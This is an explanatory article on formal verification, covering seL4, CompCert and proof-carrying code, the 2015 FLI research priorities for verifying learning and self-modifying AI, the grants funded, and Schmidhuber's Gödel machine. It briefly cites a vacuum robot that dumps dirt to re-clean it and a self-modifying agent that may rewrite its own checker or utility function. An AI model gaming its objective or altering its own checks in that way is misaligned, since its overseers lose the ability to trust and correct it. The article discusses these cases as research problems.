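# Formal verification of learning and self-modifying AI: the 2015 research priority and what became of it

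## Formal verification and what it had achieved by 2015

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property. Engineers use it mainly where a fault would be expensive or deadly, as in processors, aircraft and the protection systems of nuclear reactors. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published a list of research priorities for artificial intelligence (AI) that named verification as one of four areas of work on robust systems. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), who drafted the list, hoped in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* for proofs about autonomous machines, systems that learn their behaviour and, in the long run, systems that modify themselves. They based these hopes on earlier successes in verifying ordinary software.

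### A proof about three lines of code

Here is a program that swaps two whole numbers without using a third variable:

```
x = x + y
y = x - y
x = x - y
```

A specification states precisely what a program must do. This one consists of a precondition, that x starts out holding some number a and y some number b, and a postcondition, that x ends up holding b and y holding a. Logicians call a precondition, a program and a postcondition together a Hoare triple. The proof of this triple tracks the values of x and y through each line. After the first line, x is a + b and y is still b. The second line sets y to (a + b) − b, which is a. The third sets x to (a + b) − a, which is b.

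That covers every pair of numbers. Getting the same assurance by testing 32-bit variables would require trying 2⁶⁴ pairs, which would take more than 580 years at a billion pairs a second.

But the argument holds for whole numbers of any size, and a 32-bit signed variable in the programming language C cannot hold anything above about 2.1 billion. If a + b is larger than that, the language standard leaves the program's behaviour undefined, so the precondition must also require that a + b fit. The program also fails if x and y are two names for the same memory cell, because it then sets that cell to zero. In both cases the reasoning is sound, but the model, meaning the mathematical description of how the program runs, does not match the machine. The specification can also be wrong. If it required only that x end up holding b, the single line `x = y` would satisfy it but lose the value a.

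Nobody can reliably check a long proof by eye, so researchers write proofs as files for a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle or Coq (now called Rocq), whose small core checks every step against the rules of a logic. The trusted base is everything that still has to be right for the theorem to hold of the real system. The survey *QED at Large* (2020) traces this idea to John Rushby's work on computer security in 1981. It divides the trusted base into the formal models (of a processor, say), the components that have no formal model (often the operating system, or the linker that joins pieces of compiled code), and the tools that check the proof.

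The checking tools have bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, including one that let users prove a falsehood using a data type with more than 255 constructors. They think it very unlikely that anyone would trigger such a bug by accident and fail to notice, which seems right for honest users. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, verified the core of the HOL Light proof assistant, reasoning that so many trusted bases depend on a prover that work on it benefits them all. They proved its rules of inference sound. They could not expect to prove, within the same logic, that the logic is free of contradiction, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent logic of that strength.

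### Ways of checking, and what counts as a good verifier

Testing runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the results. It finds errors, but it cannot show that none remain, except in tiny programs. Model checking automatically explores every reachable state of a model, but a persistent problem is that the number of states multiplies with each added component.

A SAT solver decides whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, and an SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic, arrays and the like. To verify a program, an engineer has the solver search for an input that violates the specification; if the solver shows that no such input exists, the property holds. With an interactive proof assistant, a person supplies the proof strategy and the machine checks it. Heiser (2021), in *Verification and seL4*, says that interactive proof can handle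 even infinite numbers of states but takes a great deal of labour.

A verifier is sound if everything it declares proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of its class as true or false. A program that always answers "cannot tell" is sound but useless. Testing a thousand random inputs and reporting a proof if none fails always produces an answer, but this method is unsound because an untested input could still fail. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. It follows that no verifier can be both sound and complete for arbitrary programs, though a verifier can be both for restricted classes of question.

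### Programs that nobody wrote

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. A small network multiplies a list of inputs x by a table of parameters W₁, adds a list b₁, replaces each negative result with zero, and then multiplies and adds once more: f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where ReLU is the function max(0, x). A training procedure starts from random parameters and adjusts them over many examples to reduce the errors. The result is a program in the sense used above, so it can have preconditions and postconditions. But its text is a table of numbers that no programmer chose for a reason, and nobody knows how to write down the precondition "the picture contains a pedestrian".

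Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions from observations, to collect more reward. The policy is often a neural network. A proof about what such an agent will bring about requires models of both its program and its surroundings.

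### seL4, a kernel with a proof

The best-known success before 2015 was the verification of seL4, an operating-system kernel that neither learns nor modifies itself. A kernel runs with full control of the hardware, so one fault in it can undo every protection built on top. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning that its designers moved as much as they could, including device drivers, out of the privileged part. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a machine-checked proof of its functional correctness, which means that the C code always behaves as an abstract specification prescribes.

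The proof has three layers. The top layer is the abstract specification, 4,900 lines in the language of Isabelle/HOL, which describes what each system call does but not how the kernel does it. The middle layer is an executable specification of 13,000 lines that contains all the data structures. A tool generated it from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. The bottom layer is 8,700 lines of C.

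The team proved that each layer refines the one above it by defining a relation R between concrete and abstract states. They showed that whenever R links a concrete state s to an abstract state σ, and the concrete system can step from s to s′, the abstract system can step from σ to some σ′ that R links to s′. Chaining two such refinements guarantees that the C code has no behaviour outside the specification. The model lets user programs do anything, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and no user program can subvert it with a buffer overflow.

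Verifying the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years and counts 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified. The proof was 200,000 lines long. Much of the labour went into proving more than 150 invariants, statements that hold before and after every system call. For example, one invariant is that each reference in the kernel points to an object of the expected type. Most of the invariants depend on one another.

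The verification also exposed 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and a port to another processor had exposed before it started in earnest. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places that someone had forgotten to update. For example, the ARM interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active, but one part of the code compared against NULL instead. Many of these defects could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Flaws in the algorithms had surfaced earlier, during the first refinement, which led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, about half of them because of bugs.

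In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, the boot code, the management of caches and the hardware were all correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, removed the need to trust the compiler. They translated both the C code and the compiled binary into a common graph language and used two SMT solvers to prove, function by function, that the two agree. This worked for everything in the original proof at the compiler's moderate optimisation setting, and for 214 of 266 functions at the setting the developers normally use. They now assume instead that the comparison tool has no soundness bug that hides a mismatch, which is much easier to accept than the correctness of an entire compiler.

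One objection to such a proof is that the kernel may still have any faults present in its specification. Klein and colleagues partly accept this, and they responded by proving further theorems about the specification, which show that the kernel enforces access rights and, when suitably configured, stops information from leaking between partitions. The second proof uncovered many channels through which information could flow, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The proof therefore includes explicit conditions on how an operator must configure the system.

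They put the cost of the kernel with its correctness proof at $362 per line of code, against an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a lower grade of assurance. (The 2009 paper had printed that rule of thumb as $10,000, which the later article corrects as an embarrassing typo.)

### CompCert, and an attempt to break it

A proof about C code is worth little if the compiler, the program that turns C into machine instructions, gets the translation wrong. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that it does not. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, states the property, semantic preservation, like this. Write S ⇓ B for "running program S produces the observable behaviour B", where a behaviour records whether the program terminates and every input and output along the way. If the compiler turns source code S into compiled code C, then:

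for every behaviour B that is not "going wrong", S ⇓ B implies C ⇓ B.

"Going wrong" means doing something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. The theorem guarantees nothing about source programs that do this. The exemption is deliberate, because requiring identical behaviour in all cases would rule out ordinary optimisations. For example, if a program divides by zero and never uses the result, a compiler may delete the division, and the compiled program then runs where the source would have failed. The compiler may also report an error instead of producing code, since the theorem applies only when it produces code. The corollary that matters in practice is that any specification proved of the source also holds of the compiled code.

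The compiler works in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages, and Leroy proved separately that each pass preserves the program's behavior. The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, 76% of them proof.

One compiler pass decides which variables go into the processor's few registers by colouring a graph so that connected nodes have different colours. Good heuristics for this are hard to prove correct, so CompCert runs an unverified one, and a small verified checker aborts the compilation if two connected nodes share a colour. A wrong answer from the heuristic can therefore make compilation fail but cannot produce wrong code. The parser at the start of the chain and the assembler and linker at the end had not been proved correct.

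Two years later, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) at the University of Utah tried to find bugs in it. They built Csmith, a generator of random C programs, which they described in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. The hard part was making each program have exactly one correct result, since the C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 more that it leaves to the compiler's choice. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

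CompCert also had bugs, but they were in unusual places. Six of the wrong-code bugs were in the unverified front end. One made the compiler evaluate the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)` as false when it is true. Two more came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The proof was valid but relied on this incorrect description, and the assembler caught the oversized values. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then tested the development version for about six years of processor time. It was the only compiler they tested in which they found no wrong-code bugs, and it had none of the optimiser bugs they commonly found in the others.

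This is about as clean a test of formal verification as anyone has run, because the testers had no stake in the proof and used the same tool on every compiler. Later experience is consistent with the result. When Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed CompCert's known bugs more than a decade later, they found none in the verified parts. Most were in the unverified code at the end of the compiler, which expands and prints assembly instructions. For instance, a faulty check in the routine for copying blocks of memory had silently produced wrong code on four processor families.

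They also describe a subtler hazard, in which the formal specification of some operations omitted registers that the generated code overwrites. This apparently produced no wrong code, but a developer could have added a new optimisation, fully proved it correct, and still ended up with a compiler that miscompiles.

CompCert now compiles the software of Framatome's reactor protection platform. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, wanted faster code for copying signals, and the slow part was that same unverified memory-copy routine. In a variant of the compiler, they replaced it with a verified one, which also made the trusted base smaller.

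### Attack tests, and bugs at the edges

The US military's research agency, DARPA, applied these methods to vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cited it alongside seL4. Researchers rebuilt software for a small quadcopter and for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, and the programme also covered ground vehicles. They proved only some of the components correct. On the helicopter, they used seL4 to isolate the critical functions from less trusted software.

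In the summer of 2015, a team of professional attackers had six weeks with the helicopter and started with access to one part of its computer system. They failed to break out of that part or to disturb the flight controls. Such a test is weaker evidence than a theorem, since it shows only what one team could not do in six weeks. But attackers can also target the theorem's assumptions, which the proof leaves untested.

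In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system is a program that runs across several computers and must stay consistent even when messages are lost and machines fail. By reading the code and testing it, they found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to users, and some undermined the verification itself.

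None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols that the proofs covered. They were in the specifications, the verification tools, and above all the thin layers of unverified code that connect a proved core to the network and the disk. The group then wrote a toolkit that tests only these parts, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Together with the CompCert results, this suggests that once a proof exists, testing should concentrate on whatever the proof assumes.

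### What the successes had in common

All of these artefacts were small. In 2014 Klein and colleagues still described seL4 as the only verified code base of around 10,000 lines whose developers continued to change the code and update its proofs to match. Everyday operating systems run to millions of lines.

The seL4 and CompCert teams designed their software to make proof easier. The seL4 team ran the kernel with interrupts mostly switched off and restricted it to a single processor, because proofs about concurrent programs are much harder. They avoided `goto` statements and calls through function pointers. They also moved decisions about memory allocation to user programs, so the proof had to cover the allocation mechanism but not the policy. The CompCert compiler accepts a large subset of C, similar to the subsets that engineers already recommend for critical software.

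The specifications were mostly stable, because C has an international standard and a kernel's job changes slowly. When the kernel's job did change, the seL4 team had to do more proof work. Adding a system call that only bundled existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove. Adding a new kind of single-use access right changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke invariants throughout the kernel and took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

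The last shared feature is a machine whose behaviour someone had already documented. Processors do not always behave as their manuals describe, but when they don't, an engineer can amend the model. The seL4 team worked with a development board that kept delivering interrupts that were impossible according to the formal model. The proof therefore implied that the code for handling them was dead and could be removed. The team's answer was that the model could describe the faulty controller instead, and one could then prove that the kernel raises an alarm. For Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, perhaps the most salient difference between ordinary software and AI was that robots and other AI systems operate in environments that their designers know only partly, at best.

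## What the 2015 research priorities asked verification to do

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, drafted the priorities with Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute. Their document was attached, as a source of examples, to an open letter calling for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. The letter does not mention verification, and it names formal methods only once, in a list of relevant fields. More than 8,000 people eventually signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis. They were endorsing the letter's general aim, so their signatures are not evidence that they expected proofs about AI.

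The text exists in several versions. One is dated 23 January 2015, and *AI Magazine* published *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* as an article on 31 December of that year. The requests about verification are nearly the same in both. For the article, the authors changed a few references and dropped a sentence suggesting research into strong statements about the performance of learning algorithms, perhaps by extending Bayesian quadrature (a way of estimating integrals that also measures the uncertainty of the estimate). In a copy from February 2016, they also rejected the charge that their agenda was "anti-AI".

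Russell, Dewey and Tegmark counted as verification any method that gives "high confidence" that a system will meet its formal constraints. This can include statistical arguments as well as mathematical proofs, and most of the guarantees they discuss for learning systems are statistical. Their other three research areas were validity (avoiding unwanted behaviour in a system that meets its formal requirements), security (preventing unauthorised people from manipulating it) and control (keeping the ability to correct it once it is running).

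### From verified kernels to verified agents

The 2015 research priorities began with a modest request, that AI systems run on verified software such as the seL4 kernel or the products of HACMS. This would rule out many crashes and break-ins, but it would not improve the AI's decisions, because a policy that steers a car into a wall would still do so on a verified kernel.

They therefore also wanted engineers to verify the design of the AI itself. They thought this most feasible for agents built from separate modules, such as a predictive model, an estimate of the current state and a policy, where guarantees about the modules combine into a guarantee about the whole. Suppose a car has a tracker that reports the position of every obstacle to within half a metre, and a planner that keeps the car at least two metres from every reported position. If engineers prove both claims, they know the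 car stays at least one and a half metres from every obstacle without having to analyse the two programs together.

Verification is difficult because one of the modules Russell, Dewey and Tegmark list, the learning element, exists to change the others. A guarantee about the policy therefore has to cover every policy the learning element might produce. They also admitted that researchers lacked a formal "algebra" for defining and comparing designs of more complicated agents, such as those that mix quick reactions with deliberate planning.

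Because designers only partly know a robot's environment, the authors also suggested that it may be practical to prove that an agent acts correctly given what it knows, which avoids having to model the real environment. For example, engineers could prove that a car brakes whenever its internal data show a pedestrian in its path. If the camera misses the pedestrian, the car does not brake, even though the theorem still holds. Such a proof rules out bad decisions based on accurate information as a cause of accidents, but other methods are needed to ensure that the information is reliable.

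### The theorem they expected

In their discussion of validity, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote down the form that a verification theorem for an agent would take:

If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

This resembles the precondition and postcondition of a Hoare triple, but here the assumption φ has to describe streets, weather and other people, which nobody has documented the way a manufacturer documents a processor. Engineers can make the proof easier by assuming more, for example that no pedestrian ever steps off the kerb, but the theorem then covers fewer of the situations that matter.

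An agent with such a proof can still go wrong in two ways. The assumption φ may be false, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing, or the agent may satisfy ψ and still behave badly. Their example of the second, from Russell and Norvig's textbook, is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The requirement should have been to keep the floor clean.

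The 2015 research priorities stated at the outset that there was no apparent way to verify the specification itself. Proving that ψ leads to beneficial behaviour would require a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to compare it with, and none exists. This is a serious limit on the whole programme.

### How many examples a guarantee would need

Designers who don't know the environment in advance often let the agent learn, which makes verification harder. Statistical learning theory offers probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learned function has an error rate of at most ε on new examples. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark objected that these results mostly concerned somewhat unrealistic settings, such as examples drawn independently from one unchanging source, and required "prohibitively large sample sizes" even there.

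They gave no formula, but the simplest textbook bound shows what they meant. Let H be the set of functions that training could return, and suppose that training returns one that makes no errors on m examples. A function with a true error rate above ε gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε. It gets all m right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). As there are |H| functions, the probability that any bad one passes is at most |H| · e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives:

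m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

A network with one million parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln|H| is 32 million times ln 2, or about 22.2 million. For an error rate of one in a thousand (ε = 0.001), m is about 22 billion examples. The choice of δ hardly matters, because reducing it from 1% to one in a million adds only about 9,200 examples.

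This bound is very loose. It counts every setting of the parameters as a separate chance for the examples to mislead, though many settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two units along with their connections changes the list of parameters but not the output. The bound also has to hold for every possible source of data and every training procedure, even one that picks the worst function that fits the examples. Engineers often train networks that have more parameters than examples and still do well on new data, and this bound cannot explain why.

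Testing a finished network takes far fewer examples. If engineers fix the network first and then draw fresh examples, H contains a single function, and about 4,600 examples without an error are enough for the same ε with δ at 1%. The guarantee is still an average over one source of data. It does not identify the inputs on which the network fails, and it no longer applies when conditions change. An error rate of one in a thousand is also poor for a car that makes ten decisions a second, since it allows an average of one wrong decision every 100 seconds.

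Russell, Dewey and Tegmark pointed to other fields that might help, including adaptive control and the study of cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical processes. They thought these fields faced the same difficulties. They also cited early work on verifying neural networks and on partial programs. In a partial program, a designer writes part of an agent's program and leaves the remaining choices to learning, so the written part constrains whatever the agent learns. Engineers would still have to prove that the software correctly implements the intended learning algorithm.

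The institute repeated these passages in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion for grant applicants. It also conceded that software engineering methods and standards, rather than formal verification, might be the best way to achieve high confidence in large, complex AI systems.

### Requests for the long term

The long-term requests concerned systems that could surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued that the probability of such systems was not negligible and justified a modest investment, much as the small chance of a fire justifies home insurance. They did not argue that such systems were near. They also quoted an earlier panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, from 2008–09, whose members doubted that an "intelligence explosion" would occur but still saw value in methods for verifying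 the range of behaviours of complex systems.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" called partly for continuing existing verification work. If researchers understood how to extend guarantees from components to entire systems, then even very large systems could have some safety guarantees. The paper also raised a problem that ordinary software does not pose, which is how to verify systems that modify, extend or improve themselves, possibly many times in succession. A proof about the first version is worth little unless it can be shown to apply to later versions. The paper noted that Gödel's incompleteness theorem blocks the obvious method, in which one formal system verifies another of similar strength, and said it was not clear whether this problem could be overcome.

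"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also called for a general theory that links specifications to physical states of affairs. A kernel's specification refers to memory and registers, which have exact descriptions. A rule against injuring people refers to bodies, and engineers have no formal account of how the numbers inside a controller relate to them. The theory would also cover systems that do not fit the usual description of an agent, such as theorem provers and powerful prediction systems. It might make it possible to demonstrate rigorously that a system cannot take certain kinds of action or carry out certain kinds of reasoning. This is the paper's most ambitious statement about verification, and the paper offers no method for achieving it.

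### The projects the institute funded

Funding followed quickly. After the institute held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, Elon Musk announced a donation of $10 million, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell. The institute then invited proposals, most for $100,000 to $500,000, with a first deadline of 1 March, according to Communications of the ACM. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Dewey helped run the competition and later joined Open Philanthropy to lead its work on AI risk.

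The institute chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, according to its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Its later page on the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the total at $6.5 million. Three of the projects were clearly about formal verification.

The largest grant, a recommended $200,000, went to André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University. He had built KeYmaera, a tool for proofs about machines that combine computer decisions with physical motion, and had used it on ACAS X, a system that warns aircraft of collisions. That proof took considerable effort, and Platzer wanted to make such work faster for systems that contain AI. Revathi Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Andre Platzer*, lists the first year's results: the public release of the source code for KeYmaera's successor, KeYmaera X, new proof procedures, and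 a logic for proof certificates that others can check independently. These were general improvements to the prover, and Platzer's group left models of AI-based systems to the second year.

Alex Aiken of Stanford University proposed to prove that programs for probabilistic reasoning obey the laws of probability. The recommended funding was $100,813, according to *AI Researcher Alex Aiken*. Bugs tend to make AI software get worse gradually rather than fail outright, so a faulty program may still return plausible numbers, and testing can easily miss the bug. Aiken planned to verify several standard algorithms, each of which needs its own definition of correctness. For example, an exact algorithm must return the right probability, while one that relies on random sampling only has to approach it in the long run.

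The third project concerned toy agents that reason formally about their own modifications. *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (2016) gives its funding as $36,750. A fourth project, *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents*, was partly about verification. Stefano Ermon, also at Stanford, wanted methods of probabilistic reasoning that handle large problems and still produce "certificates" of accuracy. The institute recommended $250,000 for his project.

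The three verification projects add up to $337,563, about 5% of the programme, or between 8% and 9% if Ermon's is included. None of the 37 summaries proposes proofs about trained neural networks. The closest is Fuxin Li's plan to estimate how much confidence to place in a deep network's predictions. The institute had made verification one of four areas of robustness research, but it spent far more on other things, including $1.5 million for a research centre on AI policy.

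It also funded Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, who argued that proofs about self-improving systems rest on idealised assumptions, run into logical obstacles and require an intractable search for changes that are provably good. He proposed that a system should make small, reversible changes to itself and keep those that experience supports. *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (2016) lists a recommended amount of $196,650, more than five times what Ramana Kumar received for the opposite approach.

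The grant holders published more than 40 academic works within a year and a half, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017). But in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, a set of slides for a conference at Asilomar, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) called proofs about AI premature because its specifications were still unclear. They made one exception for proofs about agents that reason about systems like themselves.

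### The hopes in the 2015 document

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark expressed six distinct hopes for verification:

1. AI systems will run on verified software and hardware, with learning code that provably implements the intended algorithm.
2. Engineers will prove properties of an agent's components and combine them into guarantees about the whole agent.
3. Engineers will prove that an agent acts correctly given what it knows, even where they cannot model its environment.
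4. Researchers will be able to guarantee, with high confidence, that a learning agent will come to satisfy its design criteria in realistic conditions.
5. Guarantees will survive when a system modifies itself or builds its successor, possibly many times.
6. A general theory will link formal specifications to the physical world, so that proofs can rule out certain kinds of action or reasoning.

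## Proof as a condition for changing a program, 1996 to 2014

One way to preserve a guarantee while a program changes is to accept a change only if it comes with a proof. Researchers had worked out two versions of this rule before 2015. With proof-carrying code, a computer runs an outside program only if the supplier proves that the program obeys fixed safety rules. The Gödel machine is a theoretical design for an agent that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will bring it more reward.

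### Proof-carrying code

Users sometimes want to run their own code inside an operating-system kernel, where it runs fast but one fault can crash the whole machine. The usual protection was to check each memory access while the code ran, which slowed it down. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, did all the checking before the code ran. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and whoever supplies the code attaches a proof that the code obeys it.

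The policy consists of a precondition that the kernel guarantees whenever it calls the code, a set of proof rules, and a verification-condition generator. The generator is a program that reads machine code and produces a logical formula. If the formula is true, the code is safe.

In their example, the kernel keeps a table whose entries each contain a tag and a data word. A user's code may read both words of its own entry, but it may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel puts the address of the entry in register r0. In simplified form, the user's code is:

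```
tag  = memory[r0]
data = memory[r0 + 8] + 1
if tag ≠ 0 then memory[r0 + 8] = data
return
```

The generator works backwards from the last line and adds a condition for each memory access. The result is:

For every r0 and every state of memory, if the precondition holds, then the addresses r0 and r0 + 8 are readable, and r0 + 8 is also writable if memory[r0] ≠ 0.

The precondition grants exactly these permissions, so the proof is short. If the programmer had forgotten to test the tag, the formula would require r0 + 8 to be writable in every case. The precondition does not guarantee that, so there would be no proof.

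When the code arrives, the kernel runs the generator itself and checks that the attached proof is a valid proof of the resulting formula, so it does not need to trust the supplier. If someone tampers with the code, the formula will usually change and the proof will no longer match. If the proof still matches, the altered code is safe too. Necula pointed out in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that a digital signature gives less assurance, because it shows only where the code came from, and even trusted people make mistakes.

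Checking a formal proof takes little computation because the proof lists every step and the rule that justifies it, so the checker only has to confirm that each rule applies. Finding a proof means choosing the right steps, and no algorithm can decide for every formula whether a proof exists. Proof-carrying code leaves finding the proof to the supplier, who does it once and can use any tools, including buggy ones, since the kernel will reject an invalid proof. CompCert later divided the work in the same way, pairing an unverified register allocator with a small verified checker.

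Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that decide which network packets an application receives. They wrote four in assembly language:

| Packets accepted | Instructions | Code with proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP and address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
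| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code. Necula and Lee's prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof and sometimes needed a person to supply a fact about arithmetic. The filters ran about ten times as fast as filters written in the standard interpreted language. After 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on the network they measured, the TCP filter had saved as much time as it took to check its proof.

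These filters contained no loops, which made the proofs much easier. For a 39-instruction routine with a loop, the researchers had to write the loop invariant by hand, and they considered this the main obstacle to automatic proofs. Proofs can also grow exponentially with the length of the program, although theirs did not. In *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler*, Necula and Lee (1998) automated much of the work for a safe subset of C. Their compiler recorded the types of the values in each loop as it translated the program, and a prover used this information to find the proof.

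The kernel's safety still depends on the checker and the generator being correct. The checker took about five pages of C, but one later generator had grown to 23,000 lines, more than twice the length of the seL4 kernel. Appel (2001) objected in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that a bug in the generator could make everyone prove the wrong formula. According to *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, the first web browsers that could run Java had about one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, the generator would contain seven or eight. Appel proposed removing the generator and defining the processor's instructions and the safety policy directly in logic. This makes the trusted base much smaller, but suppliers have to prove much more.

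### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed an agent that must prove a change is worth making before it rewrites itself, which a safety proof does not show. Its initial program, p, has two parts that run side by side. One part deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, a proof searcher, looks for useful rewrites of p.

The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and p itself. The axioms can describe p without circularity because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text. They also define the utility u, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

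To find proofs, the searcher tries out many small programs that generate them. It gives shorter programs more time and increases the time limits in every round. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording an observation of the machine's own state, so an invalid step cannot get in. The search stops when it reaches a target theorem about some new program and a time t:

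u(switch to the new program at t) > u(keep running p at t)

The machine then makes the switch, provided that t has not already passed.

If the machine keeps running p, it also keeps searching, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber concluded that an accepted rewrite is "globally optimal", meaning that adopting it now has a higher expected utility than waiting for an alternative. This follows almost immediately from the target theorem. The result does not mean the new program is the best possible, and it depends on the chosen utility function, the axioms and the initial searcher.

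The machine may rewrite any part of its software, including the searcher, the axioms and the utility function, if it can prove that the change increases utility as currently defined. For example, if pressing a lever forever were the best thing to do, the machine might delete the searcher to press faster.

### A faster sorting routine under each scheme

Suppose an agent uses insertion sort, which moves each item in turn into place among those already sorted. It proposes to switch to merge sort, which sorts the two halves of a list separately and then merges them. For 1,000 items in random order, insertion sort needs about 250,000 comparisons on average, and merge sort needs at most about 9,000.

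Under proof-carrying code, a basic memory-safety policy would allow the new routine to access only the list and some scratch space. The generator would produce a condition for each access, such as 0 ≤ i < 1,000 for position i, and the supplier would need an invariant for each loop. The proof would not have to show that the routine is faster, or even that it sorts, so a routine that returned immediately without touching the list would pass.

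The host could add a postcondition that the list ends up in ascending order with the same items as before. Without the requirement to keep the same items, a routine could pass by overwriting every item with zero. A routine that never finishes would still pass, because a postcondition applies only if the program ends. The packet-filter policy banned loops to ensure that programs ended, but a routine that sorts lists of any length needs loops or something equivalent.

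A Gödel machine would have to prove that switching from insertion sort to merge sort increases its expected reward over the rest of its life. Whether it does depends on the lists the machine will encounter. If they usually arrive sorted, the switch is a mistake, because insertion sort needs only 999 comparisons for a sorted list of 1,000 items and merge sort needs about 5,000. The machine would also have to prove that saving time leads to more reward and that the gain exceeds any reward lost by switching.

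The machine only has to prove which utility is greater, not calculate either one. Schmidhuber gave the example of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the searcher, which may easily be worth the little time it takes to install if the machine has a long life. Replacing the sorting routine leaves the searcher in place, so the machine could still adopt an even better routine later. But Löb's theorem limits how far an agent can rely on proofs it has not yet found.

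The schemes also differ in who controls the checker. With proof-carrying code, an outside supplier finds the proof, and the host's checker stays the same whatever code it accepts. An agent could therefore replace its own code repeatedly and still obey the policy, as long as it could not alter the policy, the generator or the checker. A Gödel machine finds its own proofs and may replace the software that checks them. It can therefore improve its own reasoning, but the safety of every later version then depends on the proof that justified the replacement.

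### Unprovable improvements and false axioms

Many useful changes have no proof that anyone can find. Schmidhuber accepted that his machine would have to ignore them, but argued that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". This reply is weak because programmers constantly use tests to improve software. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) thought it difficult to prove ethical properties of AI systems and proposed estimating and minimising the probability of failure instead. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) observed that practical self-improving systems have since dropped the proof requirement. Some, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rely on tests.

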